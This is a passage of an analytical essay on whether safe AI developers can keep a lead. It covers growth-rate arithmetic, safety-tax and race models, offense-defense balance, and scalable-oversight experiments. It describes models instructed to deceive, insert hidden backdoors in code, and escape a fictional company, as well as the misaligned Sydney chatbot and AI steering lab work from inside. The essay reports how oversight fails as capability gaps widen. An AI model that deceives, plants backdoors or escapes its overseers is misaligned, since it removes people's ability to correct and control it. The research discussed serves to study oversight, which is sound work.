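Dai's main objection is that an AI that defers to its users may compete badly over the long run. Its users may not realise that some technology, location or reputation is worth acquiring now because it will matter later. If an aligned AI goes along with these mistakes, it will do worse than an unaligned AI that makes its own plans. Dai compares this to playing chess against a superhuman AI. You can know that your opponent is getting into better positions, but you can't stop it unless you let your own AI choose every move and play only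 to win.

Christiano replies that users wouldn't give such detailed orders. They would tell the AI to make money and keep them in control of the business, rather than to start a car company. They could also ask it to acquire influence they can use later. The AI would try to do what they would want on reflection. If users expected other agents' resources to be more useful than the ones their own AI was gathering, the AI would serve them better by gathering those instead.

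Dai thinks Christiano is relying on two different ideas of what users want. An AI that fixes a bug without introducing new ones is fairly easy to supervise, but it won't win a contest for long-run influence. An AI told to acquire influence might win in ways its users may not understand. Christiano answers that he meant the narrower tasks for one stage of training. The AI that people deploy would learn from an even smarter AI, which would know as much about the value of resources as any unaligned system. They cleared up some differences over terms, but Christiano broke off the exchange without persuading Dai.

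Dai also proposes a failure that is not among the eleven, in which an unaligned AI finds a long-term strategy that people can't observe or understand. Christiano again answers that an aligned AI doesn't need to observe the strategy, because it can find an equally good one independently. But its users still have to decide whether to approve the strategy it finds. If they can't understand it, they must either reject it and fall behind, or accept it and trust that the AI is aligned in a case where they can't check.

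Christiano's reply is convincing if people, with help from other AI systems, can reliably judge plans they could never have made themselves. If they get worse at this as AI improves, Dai's objection becomes stronger.

### When safe systems are slightly slower

Safe systems might also grow more slowly simply because their developers make them wait for human approval, avoid risky actions and obey the law. *AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world* stresses that defensive AI has to stay within legal limits that hostile AI can ignore. By Christiano's standard, alignment is not fully solved if a system is safe only because it is slower, since he expects an aligned system to work just as well as an unaligned one. Assuming that alignment is solved therefore means assuming that safety does not permanently reduce performance.

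A small calculation shows why this matters. Suppose safe systems start with 99% of all resources and their rival with 1%, but the rival's resources grow faster. Let d be the rival's relative gain each year. If safe systems grow by 20% and the rival by 26%, for example, d is 5%, because 1.26/1.20 = 1.05. The majority then lasts for

t = ln 99 / ln(1 + d)

years, where ln is the natural logarithm.

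| Rival's relative gain per year | Years until the safe share falls to 90% | Years until it falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 241 | 462 |
| 5% | 49 | 94 |
| 10% | 25 | 48 |
| 50% | 6 | 11 |
| 100% | 3 | 7 |

A disadvantage of 1% a year would hardly matter to anyone now alive. But when everything is growing fast, a small difference in growth rates produces a large relative gain. If safe systems double their resources every four months and the rival doubles its own every three and a third months, the rival's resources grow by about 50% a year relative to theirs. The safe systems then keep their majority for 11 years.

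Starting with more resources helps the safe majority less than growing faster. If a rival's resources grow 5% a year relative to the majority's, raising the majority's initial share from 99% to 99.9% extends the time it stays a majority from 94 years to 142. Keeping the initial share at 99% but halving the rival's relative gain to 2.5% extends it to 186 years.

Christiano's argument depends on both sides growing at the same rate, which would keep the safe share at 99% forever. If the rival keeps even a tiny growth advantage, the safe share eventually falls towards zero. A temporary disadvantage does little harm. A rival that gained 50% a year on safe systems for three years and then lost its advantage would leave them with about 97%. Christiano can therefore accept that alignment causes some delay, as long as the delay doesn't recur indefinitely.

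If safety gets harder as systems improve, safe systems' disadvantage will grow. Suppose the rival gains 1% on safe systems in the first year, and this gain doubles every year. Safe systems would still have 97% of all resources after seven years and 81% after nine, but they would lose their majority during the tenth. Because their share would barely change for most of that time, it would be better to watch the growth rates.

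All these figures apply only if the majority lets the rival grow. Given decades, or even several years, the majority could tax the rival, restrict it or shut it down. But it would have to notice the danger and agree to act while it still had the power to do so.

### Whether the majority can act together

An unaligned AI with 1% of the resources may act as a single agent, while the other 99% belongs to people who disagree widely. Christiano worries that several unaligned AIs could also bargain efficiently with one another because their aims are easy to state, while people who don't yet know what they want could not.

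Christiano suggests several ways around this. People could pool their resources and divide the proceeds fairly. They could hold a lottery for control of the pool, after taking time to become wiser and to agree on limits to what the winner may do. They could vote to forbid certain uses. These methods work best among people who have similar values or trust one another to behave decently, and competing companies or governments may do neither. Dai doubts Christiano's more general expectation that groups with different aims will eventually reach efficient agreements.

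Taylor's proof reduces this problem a little, because her 99 groups can act separately. But each group still has to act as effectively as the AI. The symmetry between a company and an AI with equal resources no longer holds if the company argues for months over a decision that the AI makes in a minute.

People could also hand resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time. Christiano mentions this failure in his replies to Dai and thinks it belongs in the post. A persuasive or merely useful system could gain influence this way even if the developers who take alignment seriously make no mistakes.

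### If attack is easier than defence

The growth calculation describes a gradual loss, but a rival that can destroy what it doesn't control may gain share without growing faster than the others. Christiano imagines a world where 1% of agents threaten to destroy everything unless they receive half. The majority can't use the same strategy, because it already controls most of the world and would gain nothing by demanding half. Taylor's theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes a fixed total.

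In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) argues that good AI systems would fail to protect the world in many scenarios. Attack may be easier than defence, and people may not trust the good systems enough to let them do what defence requires. He doubts that better cybersecurity or international coordination would be enough. The options he takes seriously are extreme, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI, or relying on friendly systems that people can't correct. Relying on such systems would avoid Dai's dilemma, but people would lose the ability to fix a mistake.

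A commenter on *Six thoughts on AI safety* adds that defenders need to succeed against every technology that could cause a catastrophe, with enough time to prepare for each. Holding 99% of resources might make success likely in any single case and still leave a serious chance of failing at least once. Seth Herd argues in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* that even if developers solve alignment, whoever attacks first will probably win, by hiding while their AI improves itself and its weapons. Aligned AI could presumably think of the same strategy, but the majority can't strike first if it doesn't know it has an enemy, and it may refuse to if it is decent.

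*An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* gives some reason for optimism. Attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge, which is why reformed hackers make good security experts. So safe AI that can break into a system should know a lot about protecting it. But the two tasks still differ, because a defender has to deal with every weakness and an attacker needs only one.

The balance between attack and defence probably varies between fields. Software companies can send a patch to millions of computers overnight, but nobody can do that for human bodies. *AI offense-defense balance in a multipolar world* favours several imperfect layers of defence and concludes that the overall balance is uncertain. It also warns that a decisive victory in one field could break the defences in all the others. While the balance remains uncertain, a 99% share is strong evidence that safe systems would win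 a contest over money or computing power, but much weaker evidence that they could survive an attack.

### Can goodness compete?

The danger discussed so far comes mostly from AI that people failed to align. In his July 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks whether good values might lose even if every AI does exactly what its owners want.

Christiano distinguishes the disadvantage of having to make an AI pursue chosen values from the disadvantages of the values themselves. Better alignment methods reduce only the first. People who refuse to lie or steal can't use a strategy that depends on lying or stealing, however obedient their AI is. They may also want to protect fragile human bodies, avoid causing suffering, and take time to reflect before doing anything irreversible, which can let rivals who don't care about these things move faster.

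Carlsmith's most extreme example is an agent that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. He calls its values locust-like. If burning an entire galaxy let an agent reach the next one 1% faster, a utilitarian wouldn't do it, because the galaxy could support a great many happy lives. An AI that wanted paperclips would also prefer to keep the material, but the locust-like agent would burn it immediately.

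Agreements can't solve this problem, because the locust has nothing to gain from one. In an ordinary arms race, both sides would rather spend less on weapons, so both gain from a deal to limit them. The utilitarian and the paperclip maximiser could likewise agree not to waste galaxies, but the locust wants the waste. On a much smaller scale, a careful developer has the same difficulty with a rival that wants to race, and Karnofsky now sees some AI companies that way.

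How much the locusts could take depends on the physics of space travel and warfare, and Carlsmith says he is not an expert on this. One commenter on the talk thinks there is perhaps an 80% chance that defence has the advantage in space, and so estimates that ignoring locusts entirely would lose about 20% of the future's value. Carlsmith is wary of people who sound confident about space warfare. He also doubts that a locust world would be completely worthless, since locusts would need intelligence to build spaceships and might be conscious.

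His remedy is to stop agents like this from arising, or from growing strong enough to win. This could mean restricting who may create certain kinds of AI, build up military power or settle space. He finds this frightening, because whoever enforces such limits might become oppressive or prevent the world from learning and changing. He still thinks the best futures would probably need a good deal of this control. If he is right, a safe majority can't keep its position just by competing well, and has to decide, while it still can, how much to restrict other people's freedom.

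## Models of what safety costs and what a lead can pay for

Christiano can accept a one-time safety delay but not a recurring one. Which kind a careful developer will face depends on how the safety tax changes as AI becomes more capable. People who have studied this disagree about how large the tax is, when it arrives, and whether being careful is a handicap at all.

### A tax that rises and then falls

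*Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) describes a curve that gives the amount of safety work a dangerous technology needs at each level of capability. Some people see AI safety as a problem that researchers will solve and then stop spending on, and others see it as a permanent tax on developers. Cotton-Barratt treats both views as special cases of the curve. He measures safety work and capability work in the same unit, such as dollars or researcher-months, and defines the tax as the ratio between them.

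Error-correcting codes are close to a one-time solution. Once engineers had them, they could protect any later system against noisy signals with trivial extra effort. Computer security needs continual work, because each advance in software gives attackers something new to attack. Many technologies probably fall in between, with one large problem to solve once and a smaller amount of work that remains.

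Cotton-Barratt expects the safety tax typically to peak at intermediate levels of capability. A technology that can't do much needs little safety work, and a mature one needs only routine precautions because the important safety research is done. In between, developers need both precautions and research into which precautions work. He guesses that the height of the peak matters most. The world could fairly easily manage a tax that never exceeded 0.1%, but spending 1,000 times as much on safety as on capability would take very serious coordination. A sudden or long peak would also be harder to manage.

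Cotton-Barratt's follow-up, *AI safety tax dynamics* (2024), places the peak of the safety tax for AI at mild to moderate superintelligence, when systems are smarter than people but not vastly so. He thinks the tax is low for early AGI because a system about as smart as a person has few ways to cause an existential catastrophe. It would struggle to build up power of its own, even with help from a crime syndicate, or to set up a rival AI laboratory, which takes enormous computing power and a large organisation that is hard to hide. It could quietly steer the work of an existing laboratory from inside, but the company controls the hardware and can look for such interference.

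He expects the tax to have fallen again by the time of strong superintelligence. There is probably a way to build a mind that thinks safely by design and needs little supervision, and moderately superintelligent systems will have had a chance to find it. Developers will have had a lot of practice with dangerous systems. People will also know more about which technical paths are dangerous, which should make it easier to agree to accept the tax.

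The middle period is dangerous partly because AI may automate some kinds of research long before others. Before it, automation advances at human speed, so no field can get too far ahead. After it, strong superintelligence could probably automate every field, and progress in each would depend largely on how much computing power people gave it. During the middle period, safety research could pull ahead, but Cotton-Barratt gives two reasons to expect capabilities research to do so instead. Capabilities research is easier to score, and clear scores make a task easier to automate. Good safety research may also need philosophical judgement about which directions are safer, and capabilities research can mostly do without that judgement.

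Cotton-Barratt says he is not very confident in this picture. One reader replied that a superintelligence would have only a 30% to 40% chance of being philosophically competent by default, even if it was trying to do what its developers wanted. If the reader is right, the tax may stay high for longer than Cotton-Barratt expects.

If the safety tax does peak, a lead only has to last until the peak has passed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a follower that ignores safety takes 12 months to get through early AGI, 6 months through the middle period and 6 months through the next. The leader has the same resources, but the safety tax adds 10%, then 100%, then 20% to its time in each period. This delays it by 1.2, 6 and 1.2 months, or 8.4 months in total. A 9-month lead would last through all three periods, while a 6-month lead would run out during the middle one.

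Faster research could shorten the peak. If the follower got through the middle period in 2 months instead of 6, a 100% tax would delay the leader by only 2 months in that period, and even the 6-month lead would be enough. But this assumes that safety research speeds up as much as capabilities research, which Cotton-Barratt doubts. If safety research continued at its old pace, the tax would rise to 300% and the delay would again be 6 months.

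### Costs that arrive in jumps

A company can plan its spending around a smooth curve. *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead* describes delays that a company could not schedule in advance. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, wrote the list in 2017 and published it in 2022. It describes a hypothetical company, DeepAI, that has built a system with very good general learning abilities. If DeepAI ignored the consequences, it could have the system improving itself within a year. The list gives 17 kinds of discovery that might force DeepAI to stop and redesign or retrain large parts of the system.

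For example, DeepAI might want an alarm that goes off when the system has a forbidden kind of thought. But the programmers may be unable to read its thoughts, or each thought may arise from many scattered parts, so there is no single place to attach an alarm. If the programmers try to stop it from thinking about how to deceive people, they might find that it can no longer ask them clarifying questions. In a stranger example, they limit its thinking about geopolitics and it stops working altogether, because some part of it had been using imaginary geopolitical questions to manage an internal resource.

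Other faults appear only as the system becomes more capable. If its parts compete for influence in a kind of internal market, extra computing power may let a few of them dominate the rest. The system might be able to repair itself, but only by rewriting its own code faster than anyone can review the changes. DeepAI might also discover that its plan for using the system is unsafe, and that every other plan needs a different system.

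Engineers must also fix the faults they find. The list warns that if they keep removing only the symptoms, they will eventually silence their alarms without making the system safe. The system would then fail without warning, whereas the alarms would have caused a delay that everyone could see.

Jumps like these make the average delay a poor guide to how long a lead must be. Suppose each of the 17 discoveries had an independent 10% chance of happening and caused a six-month delay. The average total delay would be about ten months, but there would be a 24% chance of three or more discoveries, whose delays would add up to at least 18 months and use up a 12-month lead. These numbers are invented, and real faults would often share a cause, but the example shows why someone who expects jumps would want a lead well above the average delay. The introduction to the list calls for a lead of more than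 a year.

Several items on the list are dated because they concern how to explain a goal to a system that has learned only from rewards, and developers can now give language models instructions in plain English. The list's author also calls it narrow and says that the real difficulty comes earlier, when researchers might glimpse through crude tools that a system wants to kill everyone but have no idea how to change it. In that case, a longer lead helps only if someone can work out how to use the extra time.

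The disagreement with Cotton-Barratt is largely about how long early AGI will stay weak. If it stays near human level for years, developers can contain a badly designed system and repair it gradually. If it could become superintelligent within a year, as at DeepAI, developers must fix the design while competitors are close to building something much more dangerous.

### What researchers have measured

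Researchers mostly measure the tax as lost performance. For a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, *SAVeR²* (2026) counts the tax as zero if the model's reasoning score does not fall after safety training.

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured the loss in a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. They trained it on 1,000 examples from either DirectRefusal, in which the model refuses a harmful request after a short, fixed thought, or SafeChain, in which it reasons at length before responding.

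| Stage of training | Average reasoning score (%) | Harmful answers to harmful questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| After adding SafeChain | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| After adding DirectRefusal | 32.5 | 0.8 |

Safety training with DirectRefusal lowered the model's performance by more than reasoning training had raised it. Results varied between models. On a test of difficult science questions, SafeChain lowered one model's score by only 1 percentage point, but it lowered another's by 8 points without making that model safer. The safety training took 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips, far less time than a company would spend looking for a method that didn't badly weaken its model.

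Safety training may sometimes improve reasoning. SafeChain's creators reported that it did so on some tests, although Huang and colleagues found losses on all three of theirs. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, points out that studies of the tax measure different things and do not justify assuming that a loss is unavoidable. But *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* reports that the best remedies still leave a slight loss.

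Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, attribute part of the loss in reasoning ability to the training method. The first few words of an answer largely determine whether a model refuses, but ordinary safety training adjusts the whole answer and disturbs unrelated reasoning. They had each model write its own answers while a frozen copy of the model, instructed to be safe, corrected it word by word. On five models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, this balanced safety and reasoning better than the older methods they tested, with the largest gains on the smallest models.

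So a good part of the tax measured today probably comes from crude methods, and researchers can reduce it. But the remedy works because the model can already refuse. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about the tax on aligning a system whose dangerous behaviour nobody can recognise, which is likely to be high, according to both Cotton-Barratt and the MIRI list.

Developers might also limit the safety tax to a small share of their work. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated?* proposes reserving expensive, very safe AI agents for the tasks that could lead to a catastrophe (less than 1% of all tasks). If such an agent costs 10 times as much as an ordinary one and does 1% of the work, the total cost rises by 9%. If it costs 100 times as much, which the post suggests might also be acceptable, the total roughly doubles. This approach would make safe systems cheaper to run, but it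 would not reduce the time needed to redesign them, and developers would have to recognise the dangerous tasks in advance.

### If customers refuse unsafe AI

A careful company could lose months to alignment and still win if customers and governments rejected its less careful rivals. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, argued in 2023 that this was likely. He thought the main obstacle to deploying AGI could be showing that it was safe. Current alignment methods rely on human supervision, which stops working when a model writes 100,000 lines of code that people can't follow. Companies could hardly use such a model across the economy without some assurance that it would obey the law.

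Aschenbrenner compared the likely public reaction to AI with the covid lockdowns, which came only weeks after society had seemed to ignore the danger. He expected the response to be incompetent but intense. If governments became too cautious, a convincing alignment solution would be even more valuable. On this view, a company or country that wants to win the race should spend much more on alignment.

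Buyers and states could protect a careful leader this way only if they could tell a safe system from one that only looks safe. They would have to act early, and their rules would have to cover systems a company uses only for its own research, which customers never see. They would also have to reach every serious competitor. American customers can refuse a Chinese model, but that will not stop a Chinese company with enough customers at home.

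*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) cites a poll in which 70% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, which is some evidence of public concern. Governments have been slower to turn such concern into conditions on deployment. In September 2026, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), the accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on how fast they develop AI. These terms fall far short of blocking every system that its developer can't show to be safe.

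Safety methods that are easy to apply can also hide the failures that would make buyers cautious. Microsoft released an early Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, that was blatantly misaligned, although the company could apparently have improved it with RLHF. Guest and colleagues suggest that this may have been good for the world, because the chatbot did little harm and made many people aware of misalignment. A well-behaved chatbot might have reassured them about later systems on which the same methods could fail.

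### The dangerous valley

Making a system somewhat safer can increase the danger from it, because the system may become safe enough for its developer to want to deploy it but not safe enough for deployment to benefit society. Guest and colleagues call this the dangerous valley problem.

Suppose a successful system is worth 10 to its developer and 20 to society, while a catastrophe means a loss of 50 to the developer and 1,000 to society. On average, the developer gains from deploying the system if the risk of catastrophe is below about 17%, but society gains only if the risk is below about 2%. At a risk of 20%, the developer does not deploy it. If researchers then halve the risk to 10%, the developer deploys the system, and society is worse off on average than if the risk had stayed at 20%.

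A safety method that makes a reckless rival's system only partly safe could persuade the rival to release it, which complicates Karnofsky's advice that a careful company should share its safety methods widely. Guest and colleagues recommend licences that let a regulator block deployment, and better protection of model weights so that fewer people can decide to deploy. They still favour alignment research, since enough of it makes deployment good for society too.

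### Racing to the precipice

A developer may accept still more risk if waiting would let a rival win. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

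Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team thinks losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. To win, the second team would have to cut its safety to just below s − Δ, where s is now the leader's safety level. Its expected payoff would then be about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects s(1 − e). These are equal when

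s = Δ/e

so this is the highest safety level the leader can choose without tempting the second team to overtake it. If Δ is at least as large as e, the leader can be completely safe.

For example, if the gap is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 and has a 40% chance of causing a disaster. The second team could overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, but its expected payoff would be no higher than if it let the leader win. If the gap were 0.5 instead, or if enmity were 0.3, the leader could choose complete safety without giving the second team a reason to overtake it.

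The leader always wins this version of the race, but it may have to give up safety to do so, in which case its lead is no longer a safe one. A rising safety tax makes this worse. In the original model, complete safety uses up one unit of capability. If it used up two, the same lead would allow half as much safety, and the leader in the example would have a 70% chance of causing a disaster.

The number of teams and what they know also matter. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster when µ is 1:

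| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capabilities | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams usually mean more danger, because the leader is likely to have a closer rival. But more teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more rivals. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%.

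Surprisingly, teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team has a reason to take more risks if it knows that it is weak, or that it is leading but has a rival close behind.

Real competitors may react less calmly than the second team in this model. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players' positions and their opponents' behaviour affected how safely they developed AI in a short, simplified race. These findings came from exploratory analysis, and each player's risks fell only on that player, whereas an AI catastrophe would harm everyone.

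### When rivals can respond

The teams in the 2013 model choose their safety levels once, so no team can reward a rival for slowing down. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms change speed at any time, from 0 (stopped) to 1 (full speed). Safety research advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Disaster becomes possible whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β.

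Fudenberg and Koh ask when firms that care only about profit would choose pacing, which means slowing development to let safety catch up. The answer depends on the effective hazard, their single-number measure of how dangerous racing is.

| Effective hazard | Stable behaviour |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, with no permanent pacing by two level firms |
| Between the two limits | Either racing or pacing |
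| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not constant racing |

In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the limits are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard of 0.9 lies between them. Both firms would be better off pacing, but a leader gains from slowing down only if the other firm will also slow down once it catches up. If the rival always races, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit by slowing down for a while, slightly less than the 0.3448 it earns by racing throughout.

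If alignment gets harder, safety research may slow down, which would lower g. In the example, lowering g from 0.5 to 0.1 would raise the limits to 0.9 and 1.8. Slower safety research can also make racing more dangerous, which gives firms a reason to stop. But Fudenberg and Koh prove that, under their assumptions, slower safety research never makes pacing easier to sustain overall. Harder alignment could therefore make the leader less willing to wait, even though it would need more time.

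Pacing also uses up the lead. The leader slows down or pauses, the follower catches up, and then both advance together at the speed of safety research. A leader whose systems are already far beyond what safety research can handle won't do this, because waiting would cost it too much profit and leave it exposed to danger for too long. A profit-seeking company that plans to race now and use its lead for safety later may no longer want to slow down by then.

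Fudenberg and Koh reach the opposite conclusion about information from the 2013 paper. If firms keep new models secret until deployment, a cheating firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds, which can make pacing impossible to sustain. In the 2013 race, a leader who knows that a rival is close is only tempted to take risks, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh's model firms can also use such knowledge to check that the other has slowed down. Real companies can respond to one another, so the newer result is probably a better guide to whether they should disclose their internal models.

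Gan models a similar race and measures it in months. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to devote to capabilities research while AI advances from automating software work to surpassing human experts in every field. Gan takes several inputs from an AI Futures Project scenario, including an 18-month race with a 75% chance of catastrophe, so the results are illustrations rather than forecasts.

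| Arrangement | Length of the period (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 18 | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 28 | 53% |
| Common rule that delays everyone by at most a year | 30 | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 69 | 6% |

Racing labs go so much faster because each considers only the part of the danger that falls on itself, while arriving early improves its chance of winning the market. One lab slowing down alone achieves much less than a rule that applies to all of them. A year's head start is commercially useful but not decisive. A lab a year ahead of two equal rivals wins the market 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level.

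The labs in this model also offset some of the benefit of better safety research by racing faster. If safety research became 25% more productive and the labs kept their old speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66%. This resembles the dangerous valley, except that better safety research still lowers the overall risk.

Gan finds that if all labs published their capability findings immediately, they would slow to the pace of the common rule, because none could get ahead. This would remove the pressure to race by removing the lead. Publishing would also help foreign rivals, an effect that is not in the model.

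Like Cotton-Barratt, Gan assumes that the worst danger eventually passes. In Gan's model, three quarters of the danger in a full-speed race comes in roughly the last three months, and the danger ends once AI surpasses human experts in every field. It might end there because such a system, if still under control, could help align its successors. If alignment kept getting harder after that point, much of the danger would still lie ahead even after the 69-month slowdown.

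## Experiments on weaker overseers judging stronger systems

Whether alignment keeps getting harder depends partly on whether people, or AI systems they trust, can still judge the work of systems more capable than themselves. Researchers call methods for doing this scalable oversight. Nobody can test these methods on vastly superhuman systems yet, so experimenters instead have a small model supervise a larger one, or a non-expert supervise a model with expertise. They then measure how often the supervisor is right.

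### Four games between an overseer and a stronger model

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how oversight changes as the capability gap between the overseer and the system it oversees widens. They had language models play games in which one side tries to do something prohibited and the other, the overseer, tries to stop it.

To compare models they used Elo ratings, which come from chess. The difference between two players' ratings predicts how often each will win. If the overseer's rating is G and its opponent's is H, the overseer's chance of winning is

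p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Players with equal ratings each win half the time. An overseer rated 100 points below its opponent wins 36% of games, falling to 24% at 200 points below and 9% at 400.

Engels and colleagues gave each model three ratings. Its general rating came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Its ratings as overseer and as opponent came from matches between the models in each game. They fitted lines showing how much a higher general rating improved a model's rating in each role. They expected these lines to be flat at both ends, because being slightly stronger doesn't help a model that is too weak to follow the rules or one that already plays perfectly. Results from a simple counting game roughly fitted this shape.

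The last column of this table gives their estimates of how often oversight would succeed against a model whose general rating is 400 points higher than the overseer's.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Role that gains more from capability | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right answer after two models argue for opposite ones | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out, with four other villagers, which player is secretly eliminating them | Overseer | 13.5% |
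| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden flaw that a model has put into a program | Opponent | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company over five simulated months | Overseer | 9.4% |

None of the four games gives reliable oversight at this gap. Debate has by far the highest score, but a judge guessing at random would score 50%, while a player acting at random would almost never win the other games.

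The percentages are projections, since no two models in the study were 400 points apart. The weakest had a general rating of 1103 and the strongest, a version of GPT-4o, had 1377. Engels and colleagues extended their fitted lines beyond this range and assumed that no model would reach the point where the lines level off at the top. They also allowed the overseer to work in several steps, choosing the number of steps that gave the best result. The finding that success generally falls as the gap widens is more reliable than any of the four figures.

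The slopes are more encouraging than the percentages. In debate, stronger models were better judges but no better at winning as debaters. If this continued, oversight would improve as long as judges and debaters became more capable together. Backdoor Code had the opposite pattern, because stronger models more often managed to write a flawed program that worked at all. Overseers caught the working programs about equally often whichever model had written them, so stronger models were no better at hiding flaws. Their advantage might therefore level off once every model can write such a program.

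Real oversight would differ from these games in many ways. Engels and colleagues told the models to deceive, and a model that learned to deceive during training might deceive better. The debates used only 20 questions from each of four datasets, and on one dataset more capable models were not much better in either role. In Wargames, a third model decided whether the AI had escaped, and a model that can describe an escape may be unable to carry one out. Many of the hidden flaws in Backdoor Code would have been obvious to a person.

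It is also unclear how large a gap to plan for, because nobody knows how many points will separate future systems from their overseers. Arena ratings may stop tracking capability once voters can't tell which of two answers is better.

### Oversight in steps

Engels and colleagues also work out when it helps to have each system supervise a slightly stronger one, as Karnofsky hoped Magma could. They call this nested scalable oversight. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

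In their simplest case, capability helps both roles equally. Let D be the total gap in general rating and A the overseer's advantage, in rating points, over an equally capable opponent. With n equal steps, the chance that all of them succeed is

P(n) = [1 + 10^((D/n − A)/400)]^(−n)

Suppose the final system is 800 points above the first overseer. The table compares a game that strongly favours the overseer with an even one.

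| Number of steps | Overseer beats an equally capable opponent 97% of the time | Overseer beats an equally capable opponent 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 58% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 68% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 61% | less than 0.1% |

Smaller steps make each contest easier, but every extra step is another chance to fail. In the favourable game, four steps work best, but the process still fails about a third of the time. In the even game, dividing the gap into steps makes failure more likely.

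So in the favourable game, a lead long enough for four steps instead of one would raise the chance of success from 24% to 68%. But if the game doesn't favour the overseer, time for more steps won't help.

In three of the four games, the best number of steps grows with the gap. In Backdoor Code, it rises to two and then returns to one, because the opponent gains more from capability and eventually has the advantage. These calculations treat the steps as independent, but one failure could cause another, since a misaligned model that got through one step would oversee the next.

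Engels and colleagues also consider developers who have to repeat the whole process. If each repetition has a chance p of permanent loss of control, and repetitions come at intervals of τ, then the chance of still being in control falls to half after

t = τ × ln(0.5) / ln(1 − p)

At a 10% risk per repetition, this takes 6.6 years if developers repeat the process yearly, and about 20 months if they repeat it every three months. Faster AI progress would therefore shorten the time even if the risk per repetition stayed the same.

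### Training a strong model on a weaker one's answers

An overseer may also have to train the stronger system, as people do in RLHF. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023), an OpenAI study, tested what a strong model learns from a supervisor that makes many mistakes. The researchers trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct answers to see how well it could do.

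Their measure was the share of the performance gap that the weak supervisor could recover:

(strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct answers − weak model)

Suppose a weak model scores 60% and a strong model could reach 80%. If the strong model scores 70% after training on the weak model's labels, it has recovered half of the gap between the two scores.

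The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest was trained with about ten million times as much computing power as the smallest. On 22 language tasks, training GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two. The strong model did better than its supervisor, probably because it already knew a lot about the tasks and the labels only had to indicate which one to do.

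Results were worse on chess puzzles. The smallest supervisors recovered almost nothing, and for any given supervisor, the share recovered fell as the student grew. Training through models of intermediate size helped considerably on chess, which gives some experimental support for oversight in steps. It helped only slightly on language tasks and, in early tests, not at all with reward modelling.

RLHF depends on reward modelling, which means training a model to predict which answers people prefer. On this task, weak supervision usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and rarely more than 20%, even when the student was only slightly larger than its supervisor. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

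The students also learned their supervisors' mistakes. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell within one pass through the training data. On language tasks, Burns and colleagues reduced this problem by rewarding the student for staying confident in its own answers when they conflicted with the supervisor's labels. For the smallest supervisor and largest student, this raised the typical share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. This method relies on the student having sound judgement, so it would be much less reassuring for a model that had reasons to answer falsely.

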